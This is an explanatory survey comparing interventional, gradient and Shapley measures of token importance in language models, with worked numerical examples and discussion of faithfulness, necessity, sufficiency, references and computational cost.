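# What Token Importance Scores Claim: Interventional, Gradient and Shapley Measures Compared

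## Importance scores and the claim that certain tokens drive the output

A token importance score measures how much one token in a language model's input mattered to the model's output. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes. Researchers also call these scores attributions and have built dozens of methods for computing them. Developers use the scores to trace an error back to a word in the prompt. Auditors use them to look for signs that a model relies on demographic details, and people who run question-answering systems use them to find which retrieved passage an answer drew on.

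The methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). Much of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "mattered". It can mean that changing the token changes the output, that the output is sensitive to tiny changes in the token's internal representation, or that the token contributes on average over many partial versions of the input.

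### Tokens, target scores and references

A language model first looks up an embedding for each input token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token. From the embeddings, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

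The analyst has to choose a single number to explain, called the target score. It is often the logit or log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of the token that the model wrote. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) instead uses the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the log-probability of an entire fixed response. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that in text generation, importance scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst has stated choices like this one.

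An importance score also needs a comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) appeals to the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The input that represents this absence is called the reference, or baseline. A black image works reasonably well for pictures. Text has no obvious equivalent, so analysts use a vector of zeros, a padding token, an average embedding or unrelated text.

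Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, has a small teaching example. The input is "The cat sat on the mat", the model's next token is "because", and the scores are gradient magnitudes:

| The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The numbers usually appear on screen as colours, darker for higher, in an importance map or heatmap. In this one, the second "the" has the highest number and "mat" comes fourth, but the course page interprets the map as showing that "cat" and "mat" did most to produce "because". The mistake is easy to make because a person would expect "mat" to matter.

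### The strong claim and its four parts

Papers describe such maps in causal language. Jin and colleagues open by asking which context tokens "drive" a model's answer, and Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, present a family of gradient-based scores as "causal attribution methods". Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, state the common reading that intervening on the high-scored tokens will change the model's behaviour more than intervening on the low-scored ones.

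Stated more fully, that reading is the strong claim that replacing a high-scored token in this input with a real alternative would change this output, and would change it more than replacing a low-scored token would. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model continues with "Paris". A high score on "France" would then mean that replacing it with "Italy" changes the answer, presumably to "Rome", while replacing some low-scored word leaves the answer as "Paris". Bau Lab recommends exactly this check and cautions that attribution is not causation.

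The claim has four parts, and a method can give up one of them while keeping the rest.

In an intervention, the analyst sets one token to a chosen value and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Noticing that prompts with "France" in them tend to get the answer "Paris" shows only an association. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods, including all the gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Papers rarely state these assumptions. Anyone who can run the model can test causal claims about the model alone directly, by editing the prompt and running it again.

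The replacement is a real alternative, meaning another token that could stand in the same place, such as "Italy". A gap doesn't qualify, nor does a point in embedding space that corresponds to no word. The analyst's choice of alternative affects the result. Jin and colleagues replaced twelve tokens in each prompt, one at a time, with random tokens of the same class (an unused letter for a letter, a filler word for a filler word), then repeated the process with a different draw. The two rankings of the tokens by effect agreed only moderately, with average rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 depending on the dataset. So "changing this token would change the output" is incomplete unless the analyst specifies the replacement or averages over several candidates.

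The claim that a token drives the output is about one particular input, with the rest of the text left in place. "France" should matter a great deal in "The capital of France is" and rather little in "Unlike France, Italy has its capital in". Describing what the word does across many contexts is a different claim, even if the description is accurate.

The claim that a token drives the output suggests that changing the token will change this output, and that higher scores should go with larger changes. However, the target score can move while the output stays the same. If editing a word takes the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.60, the log-probability falls by about 0.41, which may well be the largest drop for any word in the prompt, but the model's top choice is still "Paris". Readers told that the word "drives the output" will probably expect more than a drop in probability.

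The three measures differ in which of these four conditions they meet. An interventional score can meet all four because it records how the target score changes when the token itself is changed in this input. The input gradient uses a tiny change to the embedding instead of a real alternative token, and the changed embedding generally matches no token. The Shapley value does switch whole tokens in and out, but it averages over partial inputs, with some or all of the other tokens missing, instead of using this input. Schuff and colleagues describe gradient and Shapley methods as relaxations of the causal reading that yield softer measures of importance. A softer measure may be what a user needs, but it is a mistake to read it as though all four conditions still held.

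### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

People's intuitions about which words should matter cannot show whether a score describes the model accurately. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. According to their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those made by people, but this resemblance has no bearing on faithfulness.

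Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary heatmap tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones, even though none of the maps would show how the model reached its output. In a contrasting real example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. For one yes/no question about two basketball players, the map highlighted the name "charles", which makes no sense as a way to recognise a yes/no question. They took this as evidence that the network had learned an undesirable correlation. If they were right, the map was useful because it exposed a flaw in the network, despite looking implausible.

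Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to evaluate whether a heatmap is faithful, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map. They treat a heatmap as a claim that an experiment can check. Erasing the top-scored tokens should change the decision, and erasing the bottom-scored ones should not. A faithfulness test checks whether changing high-scored tokens moves the target score more than changing others does. This is narrower than faithfulness itself, since it tests the model's behaviour and not its inner workings, but it is close to testing the strong claim that certain tokens drive the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. A heatmap is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always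 find inputs on which it fails.

People can misread an importance map even when it is faithful to the model. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences, with each word coloured at random, and asked how important one of the words had been "to the model" on a scale from 1 to 7. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but they also rose with the length of the word, up to about eight letters, and with the strength of the feeling it expressed. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Word length also affected ratings when the colours came from a real attribution method, but the effect disappeared when bars replaced the colours.

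Completeness is the arithmetic property that a set of scores sums to the target score on the input minus the target score on the reference. If the log-probability of "Paris" is −0.1 on the prompt and −5.1 on the reference, complete scores add up to 5.0. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both have this property. For Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Completeness lets a user treat scores as shares of a total and add them up over a sentence or a passage.

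Completeness does not show that the scores are assigned to the right tokens, because randomly shuffling them among the tokens leaves their sum unchanged. Both the total and how it is divided also depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of one half. With (1, 0), it gives the first input zero and the second input one. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly and sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference.

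### How the three kinds of score arose

Gradient scores came to text from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel and drew the magnitudes as a "saliency map". They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique. They interpreted the bright pixels as those that need to change the least to affect the score the most.

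Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) did the same with word embeddings in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. For "I hate the movie", "hate" scored high in all three of their networks. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's map highlighted the second clause and assigned no importance to the first, yet the network correctly classed the sentence as very negative. It classed the second clause on its own as positive, so it must have relied on the words that the map passed over. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives miss some of what matters in highly nonlinear cases. Two years later, Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight path from the reference to the input, so that a score would not drop to zero merely because the network's output had levelled off.

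Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko later used it to explain single predictions of a classifier. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and proved that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable. They named the resulting scores SHAP. Integrated Gradients is also connected to cooperative game theory, because it is mathematically the same as a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

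Ablation, which means removing something to see what changes, also began with pictures. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and observed the classifier's output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), erased words from film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". They also trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision.

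Researchers now also use ablation to judge the scores that other methods produce. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out this use and notes a known weakness. A text with a word removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so a fall in the target score can reflect the oddity of the text as much as the loss of the word. Swapping one letter for another, or one filler word for another, as Jin and colleagues do, at least avoids leaving a gap in the text.

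## The interventional position: a token matters if changing it changes the output

The interventional position starts from the fact that a language model is a function whose input anyone running it can set at will. To test whether the word "France" produced the answer "Paris", they can remove the word, leave the rest of the prompt alone and run the model again. A doctor can't test whether a drug cured a patient this way, because the doctor can't go back and withhold the drug.

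*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect the generated text. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes this as perhaps the simplest notion of importance and the easiest to interpret, and contrasts it with the citations that some models learn to attach to their answers. A citation can show that a passage supports an answer, but the model might have given the same answer from memory, so only removing the passage shows whether the answer depended on it.

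*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) traces this position to the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation must answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". Rerunning the model with one token changed answers exactly one such question. Defenders of the position can add that the answer requires no theory of how the network works, and that a sceptic with access to the same model can check it.

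### The effect of one token and of several

Let f(x) be the target score that the model gives to a prompt x made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ. Three quantities follow.

- The leave-one-out effect of a token is f(x) minus the score on the prompt without that token.
- The replacement effect is f(x) minus the score on the prompt with that token swapped for a chosen alternative.
- The set effect is f(x) minus the score after removing or replacing several tokens at once.

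There are several ways to test a model without a token. Bastings and Filippova distinguish omission, which leaves the token out, from occlusion, which replaces its embedding with a vector of zeros. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the text unchanged and block the model's attention to the tokens being tested in every layer.

Judea Pearl's do-notation distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. For "The capital of France is", do(X₄ = Italy) means the analyst sets the fourth token to "Italy", whatever it would otherwise have been. *MindCraft* (2025) applies the notation to a film review, where changing "great" to "terrible" in "The movie was great" while keeping the other words fixed turns a positive prediction negative.

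Suppose that a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after the France prompt, and that the target score is the natural logarithm of that probability. Some invented but plausible numbers show how the three effects work:

| Change to the prompt | Probability of "Paris" | Log-probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −0.11 | |
| Remove "The" | 0.85 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Remove "France" | 0.05 | −3.00 | 2.89 |
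| Replace "capital" with "currency" | 0.02 | −3.91 | 3.81 |
| Replace "France" with "Italy" | 0.01 | −4.61 | 4.50 |
| Make both replacements | 0.001 | −6.91 | 6.80 |

"France" has an effect of 2.89 when it is removed and 4.50 when it is replaced with "Italy", and both are correct. Removing the word takes away evidence for "Paris", while replacing it with "Italy" also adds evidence for "Rome". Making the two replacements together has an effect of 6.80, less than the 8.31 sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out and replacement effects do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a user cannot treat them as shares of one.

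Sometimes a user needs to know the effect of changing a set of tokens together. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) searches for small sets of words or sentences whose replacement changes a property of the model's output, such as its toxicity or political leaning. It mostly replaces the words with underscores, so the input still shows that something was there.

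When the prompt is fixed, so is the log-probability of a given answer, so one run per version of the prompt is enough. Generated text can vary between runs, because models usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute. Goethals and colleagues point out that running the same prompt again might produce the change the analyst was looking for, so they ask how an edit shifts the probability that the output has the property. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes another method, by Chatzi and colleagues, which treats each generated token as the fixed result of the prompt, the model and a draw of random noise. In principle, an analyst can then edit the prompt, keep the same noise and work out what that run would have produced. But the analyst cannot infer the exact noise from the generated token, so the answer is again probabilistic.

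### Necessity and sufficiency

"This token mattered" can mean that the token was necessary, so the output would change without it, or that it was sufficient, so the output would stay the same as long as the token was there. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a hate-speech detector applied to "I hate women". In a good detector, "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

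Interventions can define both the necessity and the sufficiency of a token. Its necessity is the probability that changing it flips the prediction, taken over texts near the original that contain the token and receive the same prediction. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it produces the original prediction, taken over nearby texts that lack the token and receive the opposite prediction.

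To estimate these quantities, Balkır and colleagues blanked out random groups of words and had a language model fill the gaps with fluent, inoffensive text. They always blanked out the word being scored when estimating necessity, but always kept it when estimating sufficiency. They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" this way in plainly hateful sentences, using six classifiers trained on three datasets with labels for either hate speech or general abuse. They also counted how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups. Four of the twelve combinations of classifier and word show the pattern. The SHAP column gives the average estimated Shapley value.

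| Training data and word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate labels: "women" | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Founta, hate labels: "Muslims" | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse labels: "Muslims" | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse labels: "Muslims" | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

In the first classifier, the two words are about equally necessary, but only "Muslims" is nearly sufficient by itself, and the classifier flags most harmless sentences that contain it. The last two rows have almost the same SHAP score, but one of those classifiers flags harmless mentions of Muslims more than three times as often as the other. The sufficiency scores reflect this difference.

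Low necessity was associated with a different kind of error. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity scores for both words, and it flagged 37% of the sentences that abused objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". No other classifier flagged more than 14% of them. Six classifiers and two words are a small sample, and the match between scores and errors is not perfect, but the two scores seem to indicate different faults.

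The strong claim, that replacing a high-scored token would change this output, is a claim of necessity, so evidence of sufficiency does not support it. When a prompt states the same fact twice, either statement may be sufficient while neither is necessary, and both leave-one-out effects can be close to zero. Balkır and colleagues' necessity score is also a little looser than the strong claim, because many of their edits change other words besides the one they are scoring. A high score therefore reflects how the model behaves on similar sentences as well as on the original.

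*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines necessity and sufficiency differently. Necessity is the share of attempts in which changing one feature alone flips the prediction. Sufficiency is the difference in success rate between two searches for a flip, one that can change every feature and one that must leave the feature in question unchanged. If the first search always succeeds and the second succeeds 30% of the time, the feature's sufficiency is 0.7. Both measures are averages over many test cases, so neither describes a single prompt.

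### A cause of the output or a cause in the world

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effect of changing a model's input is "inherently association", using the old example of ice-cream sales and drownings. Suppose a model predicts drownings from a description of a seaside town, and raising the ice-cream sales in the description raises the prediction. Ice-cream sales don't cause drownings, but the model learned to link them from data in which hot weather increases both.

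Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a real feature of an object from the corresponding input to the algorithm and give each its own symbol. Normally the two are equal. If the town sold 500 ice creams, the input is 500. But an analyst can type 5,000 without changing the town's sales. The output responds to the typed number, so that number is a cause of the output, whatever the relation between ice cream and drowning. Janzing and colleagues argue that measuring this effect requires knowing only that the algorithm's inputs cause its output, and nothing about causes outside the computer.

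They also show how an observed association can mislead even about the algorithm. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, equally often, and always agree in the data, and the algorithm returns the first. Among the cases where the second input is 1, the average output is 1, against 0.5 overall, so the second input looks important. But if we set the second input to 1 and draw the first from its usual distribution, the average output stays at 0.5, because the algorithm never uses the second input. In general, intervening on one input leaves the distribution of the others alone, whereas selecting cases with a given value changes it. Editing one token of a single prompt leaves the other tokens unchanged, so this distortion cannot arise.

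This bears on Sarpong and Commey's claim that most attribution methods are merely associational. They define a causal effect as the change in the prediction under an external intervention on a feature. They are right if "feature" means something in the world, and rerunning a model cannot show what causes drownings. But if it means the model's input, a replacement effect fits their definition as it stands and requires no assumptions about the data. Their list of unsupported statements mixes the two meanings. It includes the claim that a feature caused the prediction, which is about the model and which a rerun can test, and the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which is about the world.

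The label "associational" also doesn't suit most of the methods that Sarpong and Commey apply it to. A gradient comes from the model's own function and uses no statistics about which inputs occur together. Some Shapley methods fill in the missing inputs independently of those present, which the survey itself calls a "hard intervention". The label does fit the Shapley methods that use conditional averages, as in the example of the two matching inputs. Sarpong and Commey also write that Janzing and colleagues' causal reading requires a correctly specified causal graph, but Janzing and colleagues separated real features from inputs so that they wouldn't need one.

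Cheng and colleagues show that an input has a non-zero average effect on a model's output if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome in the world. This result assumes that the data faithfully reflect a causal structure, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, no relevant variable is missing, and none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome. These conditions are hard to meet even for a table of medical measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them for a language model's prompt. But an auditor who finds that changing an applicant's name changes a model's recommendation has still found something important, because the complaint is about how the model uses names.

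### Whether an intervention on a token can be surgical

Grimsley and colleagues accept Woodward's account and argue that neural networks fail to meet its conditions. An intervention supports a causal explanation only if it is surgical, meaning that the other relevant variables stay fixed. If A affects C both directly and through B, isolating A's direct effect on C requires holding B fixed.

Grimsley and colleagues object to using attention weights as explanations. These weights are numbers inside the network that set how much information each position takes in from the others. Jain and Wallace had scrambled the weights, and Serrano and Smith had set many of them to zero, in some cases more than 90%, often without changing the output. Both pairs took this as evidence against reading the weights as explanations. Grimsley and colleagues agree with that conclusion but reject the argument for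 it. In the networks under study, the attention layer came last and took its input from everything before it, so in their view, altering only the weights isolated one part of a connected system. They conclude that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations at all.

The prompt is the easiest variable in the system to intervene on cleanly, because nothing in the network computes its tokens. Changing "France" to "Italy" does not alter the token "capital", and any change further on in the network results from the edit.

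Some of Grimsley and colleagues' remarks apply to more than attention, however. They write that the depth of modern networks itself prevents causal explanation by manipulating parts. They also argue that if D affects H only through intermediate variables, no surgical intervention can explain the relation, since fixing the intermediates would stop D from having any effect. By this argument, changing a token could not explain a change in the output either, because tokens affect the output only through the hidden layers. Nor could flipping a light switch explain why a lamp turns on, because the switch affects the lamp only through the wiring. Holding the intermediates fixed isolates a direct effect, but whether a word changed the answer depends on its total effect, which includes any changes it causes in the intermediates.

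The objection therefore does not rule out interventions on tokens, but it is a reason to check what else an edit changes. Deleting a word moves every later word one place earlier. A replacement may have two tokens where the original had one, or may break the grammar of the sentence. Like-for-like swaps, such as those of Jin and colleagues, avoid most of these side effects.

### Dependence and role

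Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, accept that interventions establish causal relevance but argue that people read too much into them. An intervention shows that the behaviour depends on a part of the model, but not what that part does, because the same effect may fit several accounts of its role.

When researchers suddenly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden intervention had disturbed other circuits further along, so its effect was poor evidence of what the region itself does. Similarly, after researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies from input to input. The measured effect of an intervention therefore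 reflects both the part that was changed and how the rest of the system reacts.

Hu and colleagues write about components inside a network, but the point also applies to tokens. An effect of 4.50 for "France" is what one would expect whether the model looks up the capital of whichever country the prompt names or "France" simply makes "Paris" more likely in any sentence. They advise stating the supposed role and deriving predictions that would distinguish it from its rivals. If the model looks up capitals, "Japan" should produce "Tokyo", and asking for France's largest port should produce "Marseille" even though "France" is still there. If the word merely makes "Paris" more likely, the port question should often get the wrong answer. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* recommends the same strategy on a larger scale, varying a model's components systematically to piece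 together a causal model of the whole process.

The strong claim is only about dependence, so none of this counts against it. If the network compensates for a missing token and still answers "Paris", the answer did not depend on that token, and a small effect is the right result. The objection applies to the inference from "the answer depends on this word" to "the model used this word to work out the answer", which readers of a heatmap easily make.

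### The cost of measuring and attempts to predict

Scoring every token in a prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 forward passes (runs of the model), one for the full prompt and one for each edited version. A 1,000-token prompt therefore takes 1,001 runs. Removing every possible pair takes another 499,500, and larger sets soon become too numerous to test. Liu and colleagues note that measuring leave-one-out effects can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the answer, even when analysts score whole sentences or paragraphs.

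Two versions of a prompt that begin alike share their early computations, so the model can store and reuse them. This saves about half the work in theory and made the process about 1.6 times as fast in practice. Removing whole paragraphs first, then testing individual sentences only in the paragraphs that had a large effect, reduces the work further. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of its sentences. Most passages in such tasks have almost no effect, so a few influential paragraphs may account for much of that correlation, and it is little evidence of how well the method handles facts repeated in different paragraphs.

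The third way to reduce computation is to use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer and measure the effects on that score. Sentence effects from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the large model, and effects from a model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. By combining such methods, Liu and colleagues made the calculation more than 300 times as fast and still came closer to the large model's true leave-one-out effects than earlier methods did. However, effects measured on a small model are only predictions of the large model's effects, though often good ones.

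Cohen-Wang and colleagues go further and learn to predict the effects of removing tokens, using the large model's own attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a coefficient that reflects how useful its weights are for predicting those effects. Averaging the weights over all heads works for some models but fails badly for others. To fit the coefficients, they remove random sets of tokens from each of 2,000 training examples 32 times and record how the probability of the original answer changes. This takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new prompt takes less than half the time of a single pass.

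In tests on three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that need at least 32 additional passes through the model for every prompt, and better than gradients or average attention did. After about 2,000 prompts, AT2 matches such a method in total compute, including training, and uses less from then on. Coefficients learned on a general training set also worked on particular tasks.

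AT2 differs from the leave-one-out effect because it is trained by removing many tokens at once. Each token has an even chance of removal, so the model typically sees about half of the removable text. The scores are trained to predict what a token contributes, on average, when the rest of that text is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in the same way, and also by removing the five highest-scored tokens or sentences together. Neither test measures the effect of changing one token while the rest of the prompt stays in place, which is what the strong claim is about.

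A model can also learn to describe such effects in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether and how the original model's answer would change without the hint. The trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right 58.1% of the time after the same training, and Qwen3-8B without training 8.9%. The untrained model hardly ever reported that a hint changed the answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did in about half the cases. The experiment covered one kind of hint in one place in the prompt, and Li and colleagues advise checking such descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

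Checking a single token takes only one more run of the model. A predictor can pick out a handful of candidates from a long prompt, and one run for each then measures the effect of changing it. With the invented numbers above, that measurement would support this statement: "In this prompt, replacing 'France' with 'Italy' and leaving every other token as it is lowers the log-probability of 'Paris' by 4.50."

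## The gradient position: a token matters if the output is sensitive to its embedding

Under the gradient position, the analyst measures how fast the target score changes when a token's embedding moves by a tiny amount and the other embeddings stay fixed. This is a much smaller change than swapping the word, and it doesn't require running the model again for each token. After the usual forward pass, a backward pass through the network (the calculation developers use in training) gives the rate at which the target score changes with every number in every embedding.

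The compute needed for gradient scores hardly depends on how many tokens are scored. For a 1,000-token prompt, gradients take one forward and one backward pass, while leave-one-out effects take 1,001 forward passes. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues timed a forward pass at 0.069 seconds and a backward pass at 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card.

Besides being fast to compute, a gradient describes the model at the actual prompt, so the analyst doesn't have to remove a token or choose a reference. It also depends only on the function that the network computes. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, even if their implementations differ.

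Let f be the target score and e the embedding of one token. The input gradient g is a list of numbers, one for each number in e, giving the rate at which f changes as that number rises. If the embedding moves by a small vector δ, then

f(after the move) ≈ f(before) + δ · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of the length of the move. Halving the move halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter, so in the limit of tiny moves the prediction is exact.

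The same formula estimates the effect of replacing one token with another. Swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ changes the embedding by δ = e′ − e, so the predicted change in the target score is (e′ − e) · g. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this estimate to find substitutions in a model's written reasoning that would most harm a student model trained on it, and credits the method to HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single backward pass over a 1,000-token prompt yields estimates for about 100 million swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own run.

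### One gradient, several scores

The gradient for each token is a vector, but a heatmap shows one number per token. There are several ways to reduce the vector to a number, and the resulting scores mean different things.

Suppose the prompt is "The film was fine. Is this review positive?" and the target score is the logit of "yes". Real embeddings are far longer, but two numbers are enough here. Let "fine" have the embedding (1, 0), "dull" (0, 1) and "superb" (1, −1), and let the gradient of the score at "fine" be (0.2, −0.5).

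| Score for "fine" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √(0.2² + 0.5²) | 0.54 |
| Gradient×Input | (1, 0) · (0.2, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| Predicted change if "dull" replaces it | (−1, 1) · (0.2, −0.5) | −0.7 |
| Predicted change if "superb" replaces it | (0, −1) · (0.2, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The norm is the length of the gradient vector. Liu and colleagues prove that it equals the most that a tiny move of the embedding can change the target score per unit of distance. A move of length 0.01 can therefore change the logit by at most about 0.0054. The norm has no sign, and the move that changes the score most may not point towards any word.

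Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Since e · g is the same as (e − 0) · g, it estimates how far the target score would fall if the embedding became a vector of zeros. The estimate of 0.2 applies only to that replacement. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their patterns of attribution, uses this score partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. Some papers use the same name for a slightly different score. When Liu and colleagues compare their own scores with Gradient×Input, they multiply the entries in pairs and take the norm of the result instead of the sum. For an embedding of (1, 0.4), the two products are 0.2 and −0.2, which give a sum of zero but a norm of 0.28.

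The two swap estimates have opposite signs because one replacement makes the review worse and the other makes it better. A replacement effect is positive when the output falls, so the predicted effect is 0.7 for "dull" and −0.5 for "superb".

These scores can also rank tokens differently. Let "film" have the embedding (2, 0) and the gradient (0.3, 0.1). Its gradient norm is 0.32, below the 0.54 of "fine", but its Gradient×Input is 0.6, three times that of "fine". A reader who sees only the colours can't tell which score they represent.

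Another weakness of Gradient×Input is that it can change even when the network's outputs and gradients don't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* on a network that reads handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the first layer to compensate, so the outputs and gradients stayed the same. The Gradient×Input maps still changed, because the method multiplies the gradients by the shifted pixel values. In the film example, adding (1, 1) to every embedding and having the network subtract it again would turn "fine" into (2, 1) and change its Gradient×Input from 0.2 to −0.1. The gradient norm would still be 0.54. The estimate for "dull" would still be −0.7, because the shift cancels when one embedding is subtracted from the other.

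One way to avoid the arbitrary zero is to use the swap estimate with a neutral token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, do this to train models on mathematical reasoning. A separate reward model scores each reasoning step, and they divide an extra share of that score among the step's tokens according to the estimated effect of replacing each one with a "null" token. They tried four versions of the null token with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks after training:

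| What replaces the token | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| Token that marks the end of a turn | 50.3% |

Giving every token in a step the same reward produced 50.6% accuracy, so the worst choice of null token removed the benefit of scoring tokens separately. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn token signals a finished answer, which affects the reward model's score, and that the average and zero vectors may make the estimate less reliable because they are artificial inputs that were absent from the reward model's training. Accuracy after training is only indirect evidence for this, since it doesn't measure how closely the estimates matched the effects of actually replacing tokens.

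### From a tiny move to a real token

A vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are separate points with gaps between them. In the example, the embeddings of "fine" and "dull" are 1.41 apart, and the gradient is exact only for much shorter moves.

The change in the logit along the way depends on how the function curves. Suppose that moving a fraction α of the distance from "fine" to "dull" changes the logit by −0.7α + 0.9α². The gradient at "fine" captures only the first term.

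| Fraction of the way to "dull" | Gradient's prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0070 | −0.0069 |
| 0.1 | −0.070 | −0.061 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.125 |
| 1 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

The prediction is almost perfect near the original word, but it has the wrong sign at the only point on the line that matters for the strong claim. The curvature in this example is deliberately strong, and a gentler curve would make the prediction less wrong.

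*DataDignity* (2026), which traces a model's answers back to training documents, states the same limit for a related estimate. It blends a document's vector into the model's internal state with a weight α, and the estimate is accurate only when α is small enough that the α² terms don't dominate. Swapping one token for another corresponds to α = 1.

The estimate for a real replacement therefore fails when the function bends sharply between the two embeddings. It also fails when the output has levelled off at the current input, so that the gradient is close to zero even though a large change to the embedding would change the output. The estimate covers only one-for-one swaps, not deletions, which also shift the later words.

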